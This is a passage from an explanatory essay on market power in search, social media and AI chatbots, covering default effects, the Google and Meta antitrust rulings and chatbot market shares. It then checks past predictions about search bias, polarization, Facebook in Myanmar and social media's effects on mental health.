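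Some people also stay with a default search engine out of carelessness. Among people in the default-change group who were still using Bing at the end, 38 percent said they wanted to use it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

These results suggest a change to the switching condition. With b at zero, the share of people who leave a default is

(1 − φ) × P(q̃ > s)

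where φ is the share of people who never think about the matter, q̃ is the advantage they *believe* the rival has, and P is the probability that this belief exceeds the cost of moving. The researchers estimate that s is negligible and φ is 34 percent. If 30 percent of the attentive people thought Bing was better, then only about 20 percent of everyone would use it.

However, most people do prefer Google. In the researchers' model, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after getting to know it. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent, which means many people hardly care which one they use. Even when offered $25, about a quarter stayed with Google.

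The economists then simulated what various remedies would do.

| Change | Effect on Bing's share | Effect on each consumer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs | From 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 |
| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | Up 1.3 points | Small gain |
| Make Bing the default on every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Make Bing the default at first, then show a choice screen | Up 15 points | About zero |
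| Give Bing Google's search and click data | Almost none | Almost none |

The experiment left out phones, where Google's share is higher and settings may be harder to change, and its participants were better educated than Americans in general. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in lawsuits. But the main comparison, between people who had tried Bing and people who hadn't, is simple and doesn't depend much on the model.

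Defaults matter for AI products too. The Next Web reports that Google now puts AI answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of nearly four in ten American searches. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), use of these automatic answers has kept climbing, while use of AI Mode, a conversational version of Google that people have to choose, grew quickly at first and then softened. Similarweb also credits much of Gemini's growth to Google's search engine, Android phones and office software.

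Building a product into widely used software doesn't always win users. Microsoft controls the most common desktop operating system, but it hasn't been able to make its chatbot, Copilot, a habit for the public, even though it builds Copilot into Windows, its Edge browser and its office programs. The Copilot website draws very few visits, although most of Copilot's use happens inside other Microsoft programs and isn't counted in those visits. By The Next Web's account, the number of Americans using the Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31 percent in a year. Google was protected from Bing by people's unfamiliarity with it, but Copilot had no such protection because many people had already tried ChatGPT.

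### The Google rulings

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search deals in 2020, and on August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. He found that its agreements with phone and browser companies had closed off a substantial part of the market and had "constrained the query volumes of its rivals", as quoted by The Stack. Rivals learn less from fewer queries, so Mehta was giving the data feedback more weight than Allcott and his colleagues later did. He also found that Google had been able to raise its advertising prices without constraint and, in a passage quoted by Allcott and his colleagues, that its internal experiments suggested it could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Both findings meet the test of power set out above.

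Mehta announced the remedies on September 2, 2025, and they were milder than the government wanted. He refused to order a sale of Chrome or a conditional sale of Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google may still pay to be the default, but it may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome and some other products, including Gemini, so it can't pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and no other chatbot. It also has to share some search data with competitors, according to *Google Dodges Breakup In Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

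Chatbots hardly existed as competitors to Google when the government sued, but they became part of the reason Judge Mehta did not break the company up. "GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted by MLex.

If Allcott and his colleagues are right, these remedies will not change much. They predict almost no effect from sharing data, and a ban on exclusive deals does little if Google can still pay Apple to keep Google as the default. Banning the payments might do more, although Apple could keep Google without payment because Apple's customers like it.

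Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warn that unless the court bans Google from paying to be the default search engine, it will buy future defaults with the profits of its illegal conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google responds that competing on the merits is never illegal (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides have asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

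In a separate case about the software that places advertisements on websites, another judge, Leonie Brinkema, also found that Google had broken the law. In September 2026 she too declined to break up the company. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents the outcome as a victory, because Google must make its products work closely with those of its rivals. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs for the government in both cases, argues that the two judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law.

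### Advertising revenue

Advertising lets a company give its product away and still pay for everything else it needs. Google auctions ad space beside its search results. More searches attract more advertisers, who bid up the price of that space, so each search earns more money.

Earning more per search makes it easier to buy default placement. During the search trial, a witness for Google revealed that the company paid Apple 36 percent of the revenue from searches in Safari, Apple's browser. If Google earned 10 cents from such a search, it would give Apple 3.6 cents. A rival with fewer advertisers might earn only 5 cents, and would have to give Apple 72 percent of that to match Google's payment. Facebook's advertising business similarly paid for its acquisitions.

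AI companies are in a weaker position here. Every chatbot answer uses costly computing, so a free user can easily cost more than they bring in. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions and business customers and has started to sell advertisements, but it still relies on investors to fund its expansion. Google can pay for Gemini with money from search advertising, so it would be far better placed than OpenAI to keep a free chatbot running if investors lost patience with AI.

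### Buying rivals

A company can buy a rival service that its users' friends are joining. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees, and the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. People who left Facebook for either app were then still using one of the company's products. Google bought Android in 2005 and YouTube in 2006, though these purchases took it into new markets more than they removed rivals.

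The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust suit against Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC lost in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg held that it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether Meta had one when it bought the apps. He found that Meta did not, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

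The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive its antitrust case against Meta, which alleges that the company monopolizes "personal social networking services", a market centered on friends and family (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Meta responds that friends now account for less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent of those in Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). This is a good argument in court, and it also implies that b has fallen. Someone who mostly watches videos by strangers loses little by watching them on TikTok, so the network effects that made Facebook powerful may protect it less than they used to.

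Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company (this case and the two against Google).

The leading AI companies have become too expensive for most buyers, so large companies tend to invest in them or hire their people. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the startup Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology. In 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of Meta's AI work. Such deals can remove a competitor without an ordinary takeover.

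### How concentrated AI is

ChatGPT's share of chatbot use ranges from under half to over four-fifths, depending on the measure. The table uses figures from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Largest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to seven chatbot websites | October 2026 | 56.6% | Gemini, 24.7% |
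| Website and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% |
| Share of the chatbot app market | Early 2026 | 45.3% | Gemini, 25.2% |

Web visits leave out apps, where most chatbot use happens. Session counts favor products that people open many times a day. None of these measures properly covers AI inside other products, such as the answers in Google Search or the assistant in WhatsApp.

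The market has become less concentrated when measured by web visits. In February 2025, ChatGPT had 76.5 percent of visits and Claude had 1.4 percent. Claude's share had risen to 11.7 percent by October 2026. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the seven websites fell from about 6,000 to about 4,000, which is roughly half of Google's level in search. Measured by sessions, the index would still be above 6,500.

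ChatGPT lost this share because its rivals grew, not because its own visits fell. Momentic's figures show it receiving between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month from July 2025 to October 2026, with no clear trend. Newcomers to AI may have picked other products, or ChatGPT users may have added a second chatbot. Neither would show how hard it is to draw a settled user away. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45 percent of new users of Claude's website now stay for six months, up from 25 percent. Either rising switching costs or a better product could explain that increase.

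Programmers can switch between AI models more easily than most users. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's new model with a command that works for any service that copies OpenAI's interface, so changing supplier meant little more than typing a different address and model name. The models were also close in quality. On one widely used index, Anthropic's best model scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and the top models from OpenAI and Google 53 each. When four companies are this close, none can raise prices much without losing business customers.

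Kimi also matters because Moonshot has released its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model like this, and the maker can't take it back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the maker's service. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

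Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. As Raschka notes, companies may also have had stronger unreleased models for some time.

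A gap of a few months limits what a closed company can charge for ordinary work. A law firm that needs contracts summarized can use last spring's best model just as well. The gap matters more when a slight lead is valuable, as in finding software flaws before attackers do.

The cost of computing makes it harder for a small team to build a leading AI product. Page and Brin could start Google with a $100,000 check. Altman has said that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million, and newer models need far more chips and data centers. Open weights don't remove this obstacle, because hardly anyone can run a model as large as Ergo at home. Its roughly 1.1 trillion adjustable numbers would need 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Someone also has to pay to develop the next open model, and the best American one comes from Amazon.

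Companies that were already rich own large parts of the AI industry. Google has its own models, chips, data centers and phone software, and in early 2025 it also owned about 14 percent of Anthropic. Microsoft received about 27 percent of OpenAI when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Amazon, which had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, is also the largest investor in OpenAI's $110 billion round. If every ChatGPT user moved to Claude, OpenAI might not survive, but Amazon would still own part of Anthropic and rent computers to it.

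## What was foreseen about search engines and social networks, and what was found

Before Google was a company, its founders described in print how a powerful search engine might be used to cheat its users. Other people later predicted that the internet would divide citizens into hostile groups, that social networks would help bring down dictators, and that Facebook would contribute to ethnic violence in Myanmar. Some of these predictions were at least partly right.

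An effect is foreseeable if somebody could have predicted it from the evidence available at the time. This depends a great deal on who is predicting. In 2013 a journalist living in Myanmar could see dangers in Facebook that an engineer in California could not. It also depends on exactly what they predict. A forecast that social networks will make some users unhappy gives only the kind of effect. Hardly anyone forecasts the degree and timing as well, for example that within ten years social networks will add two percentage points to the rate of depression among students.

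The sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic essay on effects that people fail to foresee, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, in 1936. Merton warned that unanticipated effects aren't always unwanted. Later writers often used "unintended" to mean "unanticipated", but a dentist expects drilling to hurt without intending the pain. The political scientist Frank de Zwart complained in 2015 that this usage hides effects that people expected and accepted. When a company knows that a product will harm some users and sells it anyway, the phrase "unintended consequences" makes the harm sound unexpected.

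Merton also listed reasons why people fail to anticipate effects. They may lack knowledge, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. Or they may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other effects. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest".

### Advertising and search results

Brin and Page warned about advertising in an appendix to their 1998 paper. When they searched for "cellular phone" in their prototype, the top result, because of its high PageRank, was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have difficulty justifying that result to its advertisers.

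In their other example, a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage to people who searched for its name. The airline happened to have bought an expensive ad tied to that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and lost the revenue from it. More generally, the better the results, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

Brin and Page worried most about bias that nobody would notice. OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its search results. This caused an uproar, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. But a search engine could quietly add a little to the scores of "friendly" companies and subtract a little from competitors' scores, and Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate that. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm".

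Google began selling advertisements in 2000 and sold shares to the public in 2004. Its *Founders' IPO Letter* that year described the company as providing "unbiased, accurate and free access to information". The founders added, in a passage reproduced in *Google on Not Being Evil*, that Google took no payment for its search results. So they had anticipated the bias and said they neither intended nor wanted it.

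OpenText reportedly sold places in its ordinary search results, but nobody has shown that Google does. Google sells ads separately and labels them, although the labels have become less conspicuous.

The fear that search engines would favor friendly companies came closer to the truth, though Google favored its own service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its shopping-comparison service at the top of its results and demoting rival services. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. But in 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission had closed an investigation into similar complaints, because it thought Google could plausibly defend the changes as improvements. Brin and Page had expected this sort of difficulty when they wrote that even experts find it hard to evaluate search engines.

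As in the airline example, many companies buy ads on searches for their own names, even though Google already shows people their homepages. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested the value of such ads to eBay by switching them off on searches that contained the word "eBay". Almost everyone who would have clicked the ad clicked the free link instead. eBay stopped buying these ads and saved more than $50 million a year. A smaller company may have a better reason to pay, because a rival's ad could otherwise appear above its free link.

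Google's founders, Brin and Page, expected advertisers to gain at users' expense. They did not foresee that a search engine might also exploit advertisers who had nowhere else to go. In a passage quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta found that Google could raise its ad prices freely and that its text ads had become a worse product. Advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and they could no longer turn off keyword matching, which shows an ad on searches similar to the words its buyer chose.

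It is hard to say how much worse advertising has made search results for users, because there is no Google without ads to compare with the real one. In 2024 the computer scientist Janek Bevendorff and colleagues published a study that tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews over a year. The highest-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized for search engines than the rest, and to have more links that earn the writer a commission. But Bing and DuckDuckGo had similar problems, so the cause may be the amount of money in online shopping generally.

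The appendix therefore predicted the kind of effect well, but not its size or timing. Unlike most people who warn about a technology, its writers were about to be in charge of the one they warned about.

### The politics of search

Lucas Introna, who studies technology and organizations, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a broader prediction in a 2000 essay, reprinted as *Shaping the web* (2007). They argued that search engines systematically leave out some sites and favor others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They doubted that competition would correct this, and thought that search would come to serve mass tastes if left to the market. They wanted public oversight, and they wanted search companies to disclose how they rank pages.

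A decade later neither had happened. Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, examined the predictions one by one and found several of them weak. Publishing the exact formula would mostly help spammers, and would let rivals copy the best engine until all of them gave the same results. Users were also more careful than critics supposed. When experimenters secretly reversed the order of Google's results, people spent longer looking and clicked further down the page. More than 60 percent of searchers used more than one search engine, so there was real competition.

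Granka worked in user research at Google, and two of these points look weaker now. An earlier paper on the reversed results, which Granka co-wrote, emphasized how strongly people trusted Google's order, even when the top results were less relevant. On competition, nearly all the participants in the 2024 experiment by Allcott and his colleagues were Google users. Introna and Nissenbaum's doubts about choice now seem better founded than Granka's confidence in it.

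Another prediction from those years was that search engines would make popular sites ever more popular. A site that many others link to ranks highly, so more people find it and link to it, which pushes it higher still. Some researchers called the result "Googlearchy". *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* cites a simulation in which a good new page took more than 60 times as long to be discovered when people relied heavily on a search engine as when they only followed links.

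Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, expected to confirm this. Let k be the number of links to a site and t its traffic. If people only follow links, t should be proportional to k. If they only use search engines, two more facts come in. A page's rank r (1 for the top page) falls as its links increase, roughly as k^(−1.1), and clicks fall with rank, roughly as r^(−1.63). Combining them gives

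t ∝ (k^(−1.1))^(−1.63) ≈ k^1.8

A site with ten times as many links to it as another should get ten times the traffic if people find sites only by following links, and about 63 times the traffic if they find them only through search engines.

When the researchers plotted links against traffic for 28,164 sites, they found that traffic rose less than proportionally, so a site with ten times the links got less than ten times the visitors. The simple model failed to predict this because it left out what people search for. Most searches are specific and match only a small number of pages. A giant news site, for example, doesn't compete for a search about repairing one model of accordion.

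This was a good test because the researchers published a result that contradicted their expectation and could explain it. But their traffic data came from people who had installed a particular toolbar, and it covered all visits to a site, not only those from search engines. The study also describes the web of 2005.

For news searches, by contrast, *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found that Google favored well-known outlets, and national outlets over local ones, in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. It did not find a meaningful direct link between an outlet's political leaning and its prominence. Some popular outlets, such as English tabloids, score poorly on measures of quality. Granka had suggested that both patterns might hold at once, which now seems about right. Big sites would win broad searches such as "obama", and smaller ones would have a chance on narrower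 searches such as "obama health care plan".

Introna and Nissenbaum foresaw that outsiders would have trouble checking how search engines rank results, but they had no power to do anything about it. *Does Google shape what we know?*, a later assessment of their essay, calls Google's ranking a black box, and outsiders still can't check much of it.

### Like-minded enclaves

The law professor Cass Sunstein published *Republic.com* in 2001, three years before Facebook launched. He argued that the internet lets people filter their news until they read only a "Daily Me", and that, left to themselves, they will choose sources and companions they agree with. He thought people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them become more extreme, so the country would divide and citizens would share fewer facts and experiences.

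There is decent evidence that discussion among like-minded people makes them more extreme. In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and people within each group disagreed less.

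Researchers tested the rest on Facebook during the 2020 US election. Meta worked with outside academics, who had the final say over the papers' conclusions but depended on Meta for the data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American user got 50 percent of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15 percent from people and pages on the other side. The typical feed was therefore lopsided but far from closed to opposing views. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

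The team then cut the like-minded material by about a third for some of the 23,377 volunteers in the experiment. After three months, those volunteers were no less extreme than the control group and disliked the other party just as much. In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking by engagement. These users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

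These results leave open whether social media divides people, though many took them as proof that it does not. Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual. Three months is also a short time for adults who had been using Facebook for a decade. And the experimenters changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If social media divides a country by changing how politicians and journalists behave, it would affect those people and the control group alike, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

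Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that could reorder a user's feed without the company's permission. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it showed some of the 1,256 volunteers fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and showed others more. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed volunteers' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. The effect is small and nobody knows how long it lasts, though the researchers estimate that feelings in the United States take roughly three years to change that much.

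In 2026 Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users of X had either the ranked feed or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who moved from newest-first to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues. Moving the other way had no such effect. The researchers found a likely reason: the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. This may be why the Facebook experiment found so little, since it only switched ranking off. Neither change in the X experiment affected how much people disliked the other party.

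Other evidence also counts against Sunstein's forecast, at least in its simple form. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had grown most among Americans over 75, who used the internet least. When Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side, Republicans became more conservative. If hearing opponents can push people apart, enclaves can't be the only cause of polarization. Sunstein was right that people would cluster, but he overestimated how completely, and his account of why clustering matters is still disputed.

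### Hopes for democracy around 2011

In early 2011, protests in Tunisia and Egypt brought down two dictators within a month. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran an Egyptian Facebook page against police brutality, told CNN that to liberate a society you should "just give them the Internet". Granka recalls that scholars around 2000 already often had a utopian view of the internet and expected it to give more people a voice.

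Social networks helped bring crowds together. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson surveyed 1,050 people who had joined the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Nearly half had first heard about the protests face to face, and 28 percent through Facebook. Those who used social media for politics were more likely to have come on the first day.

The best causal evidence comes from Russia, where a wave of protests began in December 2011. A city with many social media users might have had protests anyway, because it was younger or richer. To separate the effect of social media from such differences, the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova used the way VK, Russia's largest social network, first spread. Pavel Durov started VK while at university in St. Petersburg, and his fellow students were among its first users. They told friends at home, so VK caught on early in the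 cities they came from. The economists compared these cities with otherwise similar ones that had sent students to the same university a few years before or after, and so had no such head start. They estimated that 10 percent more VK users raised the number of protesters by 19 percent.

The same study found that VK increased support for the government. VK seems to have made it easier for people who were already angry to organize, rather than making more people angry.

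Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. Ghonim said in a 2015 talk that he had been wrong. The optimists had foreseen that social networks would affect protest, and assumed that democracy would follow. Evgeny Morozov had warned against this assumption in *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011 as the protests were spreading. He expected governments to use the same networks to spread propaganda and watch their opponents, and many did.

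Whether social media has been good or bad for democracy overall depends on the country and on which effects are counted. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies in 2023. Most of the studies linked digital media to more political participation, but also to lower trust in institutions and, especially in established democracies, to more polarization. Most of these studies were correlational.

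### Facebook in Myanmar

Until 2014 few people in Myanmar could afford a phone. Then the government let foreign phone companies in, the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50, and millions of people went online within a few years. Many of them used little of the internet besides Facebook. The country was emerging from decades of military rule, and mobs had attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2012.

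Early warnings about Facebook in Myanmar reached the right people at the company. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the filmmaker Aela Callan met a Facebook vice president at the company's headquarters in November 2013 to talk about hate speech in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false rumor of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay, where two people died. In May 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that their site might play the part that radio had played in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. At the time, Facebook had two people who could review posts in Burmese.

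In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators estimated that at least 10,000 people were killed, and their chairman said that social media had played a determining role. In November 2018 Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to keep people from using the site to incite violence.

At least two years before the violence, the critics named the country, the victims, the mechanism and a historical parallel, which is remarkable for a forecast. Facebook did not intend or want the violence, but from 2013 it could hardly claim that nobody had anticipated the danger.

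It is uncertain how much Facebook added to the violence in Myanmar. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades and could have burned villages without Facebook. Madden's comparison with Rwanda gives some idea of how large the effect might have been. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could pick up the main hate radio station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated in 2014 that its broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the genocide. There is no estimate of that quality for Myanmar. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily, and that this difference disappeared during local internet outages. Their study shows that online hatred can add to real violence.

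### The "like" button

Facebook introduced the "like" button in February 2009. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, Rosenstein (2026) recalls helping to create it as a young, optimistic engineer who hoped it would help people connect with friends. He now thinks it became a tool for capturing attention, and that it encourages people to compare themselves with others and keep refreshing their feeds. He was pleased that Meta agreed, in its 2026 settlement, to stop showing minors how many likes they have.

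The Like button had two effects that were not obvious from its purpose as a friendly gesture. It gave Facebook a simple record of what each person enjoyed, which engagement ranking relies on. It also put a public score on everything people posted, and people respond to scores. William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people posted more anger after their angry posts had earned more likes and shares than usual. In an accompanying experiment, they randomly assigned such feedback to volunteers and found the same pattern, so the likes were probably a cause.

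In Merton's terms, the compulsive use was unanticipated, unintended and unwanted by Rosenstein. It was probably more welcome to a company that sold advertising by the view. Someone could have anticipated it, because psychologists had known since the 1950s that unpredictable rewards make a habit hard to break. In 2007 B. J. Fogg, who taught a Stanford course on persuasive technology, had students build Facebook apps using such principles, and the apps gained millions of users within weeks.

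Rosenstein blames the profit motive, writing that addiction is more profitable than connection. But he is recalling his intentions 17 years later, and he runs a nonprofit that campaigns for a different economic system, so he has a reason to favor this explanation. A careful comparison of commercial networks with nonprofit ones such as Mastodon, which have similar buttons, would be better evidence than former employees' recollections. If users of the nonprofit networks chase approval just as hard, much of the trouble comes from showing people a score, and changing who owns the network wouldn't fix it. If they don't, that would support Rosenstein.

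### Mental health

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) made use of the way Facebook spread from college to college between 2004 and 2006. They had more than 350,000 answers to a national survey of student health and knew when Facebook had arrived at each of 775 colleges. They couldn't simply compare students before and after, because other things were changing as well. Instead they compared the changes:

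effect = (change at colleges that had just got Facebook) − (change at colleges still waiting for it)

Suppose that the share of students with symptoms of depression rose from 25 to 29 percent at colleges that got Facebook and from 25 to 27 percent at colleges without it. The estimated effect of Facebook would then be two percentage points. This estimate is right only if the share would have risen equally in both groups without Facebook. It might not have, since Facebook went to the most selective colleges first, but the economists found no sign that the groups' trends differed before it arrived.

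Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and a shift of this size would move someone from the middle to a point where about 53 percent of people are doing better. If a quarter of students were above some threshold for depression, shifting everyone by that much would put nearly 28 percent above it. The effect was larger for students who were likely to compare themselves unfavorably with others.

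Other researchers have paid people to leave. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with a plus sign for better wellbeing.

| Study | Who took part | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin | US college students, 2000–2008 | Facebook arrived at their college | −0.085 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | 1,661 US Facebook users, 2018 | No Facebook for four weeks | +0.09 |
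| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | 19,857 US Facebook users, 2020 | No Facebook for six weeks | +0.060 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | 15,585 US Instagram users, 2020 | No Instagram for six weeks | +0.041 |

In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook freed up about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They also knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarized. After the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. The 2020 experiment ran in the last weeks of a bitter election campaign, when a break from Facebook might do more good than usual. Its control group also left Facebook for the first of the six weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of staying away for five more weeks. All three experiments relied on volunteers who knew they had given something up and may have expected to feel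 better.

Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to block all mobile internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving calls and texts. Participants' mental health, wellbeing and attention improved more than in the Facebook experiments. But only about a quarter of them kept the block on for most of the period, and the experiment can't separate the effect of blocking social media from the effect of blocking everything else online.

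These figures agree better than one might expect from such different methods, but they don't measure the same thing. Facebook's arrival at a college changed everybody's social life, whereas someone who leaves alone still has friends on it and may miss parties. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues showed how large this difference can be by asking American students to put a price on leaving. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the university leave, including themselves. An experiment that removes people one at a time could therefore miss much of the harm.

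Most of the public argument is about children, but almost none of this evidence concerns them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012, and points out that girls, who use social media more, have fared worse. Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, replies that the rise has many possible causes and that studies following teenagers over time find small and mixed associations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their wellbeing. Haidt answers that counting television and Instagram together hides the effect on girls.

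Experiments would help more than further surveys. Orben and colleagues planned one for 2026 in Bradford, England, with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. It would limit social media to an hour a day for whole year groups at once, so that friends cut back together.

### Hits, misses and memory

People remember correct warnings and forget failed ones, so the warnings about Myanmar and the appendix by Brin and Page may look more impressive now than they should. People also misremember their own predictions. In 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

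Forgetting alone can make poor forecasters look good. Suppose critics issue 100 warnings about a technology and 30 come true. If people later remember 80 percent of the correct warnings and 10 percent of the wrong ones, they will recall 24 hits and 7 misses, and the critics will seem to have been right 77 percent of the time.

A fair test of forecasting is to score every forecast in a fixed set. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. In 2002 a panel organized by Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and found 86 percent of them right or essentially right. Volunteers organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the figure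 at under half. They later scored his predictions for 2019 and judged more than half of them plainly false, often because Kurzweil had expected things too soon.

Forecasters can do well at predicting what kinds of technology are coming, particularly in computing, but they often do badly at predicting when. Their scores also depend heavily on who does the grading. These lists mostly concern what machines would be able to do. Nobody has scored warnings about social effects as systematically, and those are probably harder to get right.

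Some of the failures are easy to find. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people in 73 Pittsburgh households became lonelier and more depressed as they used the internet more. Newspapers around the world covered the finding. When the researchers went back to the same households, most of the bad effects had gone, and they published that as well. In 1941 a doctor named Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio crime dramas and horror films, but her report is not remembered as an accurate warning.

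A warning can also seem foolish in hindsight because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

The hindsight objection is strongest against sweeping forecasts such as Sunstein's or Ghonim's, because someone forecast the opposite of each just as confidently. It is weaker against Brin and Page, who described a conflict of interest they had already seen at work in other search engines. It is weakest in the case of Myanmar, where people had died after a rumor spread on Facebook three years before the army's campaign. But Facebook operated in well over a hundred countries, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar warnings it received about places where nothing happened. Ignoring them was inexcusable if there were only five,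 but if there were five thousand, its staff would have needed some way to tell which ones to believe, such as checking whether violence had already begun.

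## Predictions about AI products, checked against events so far

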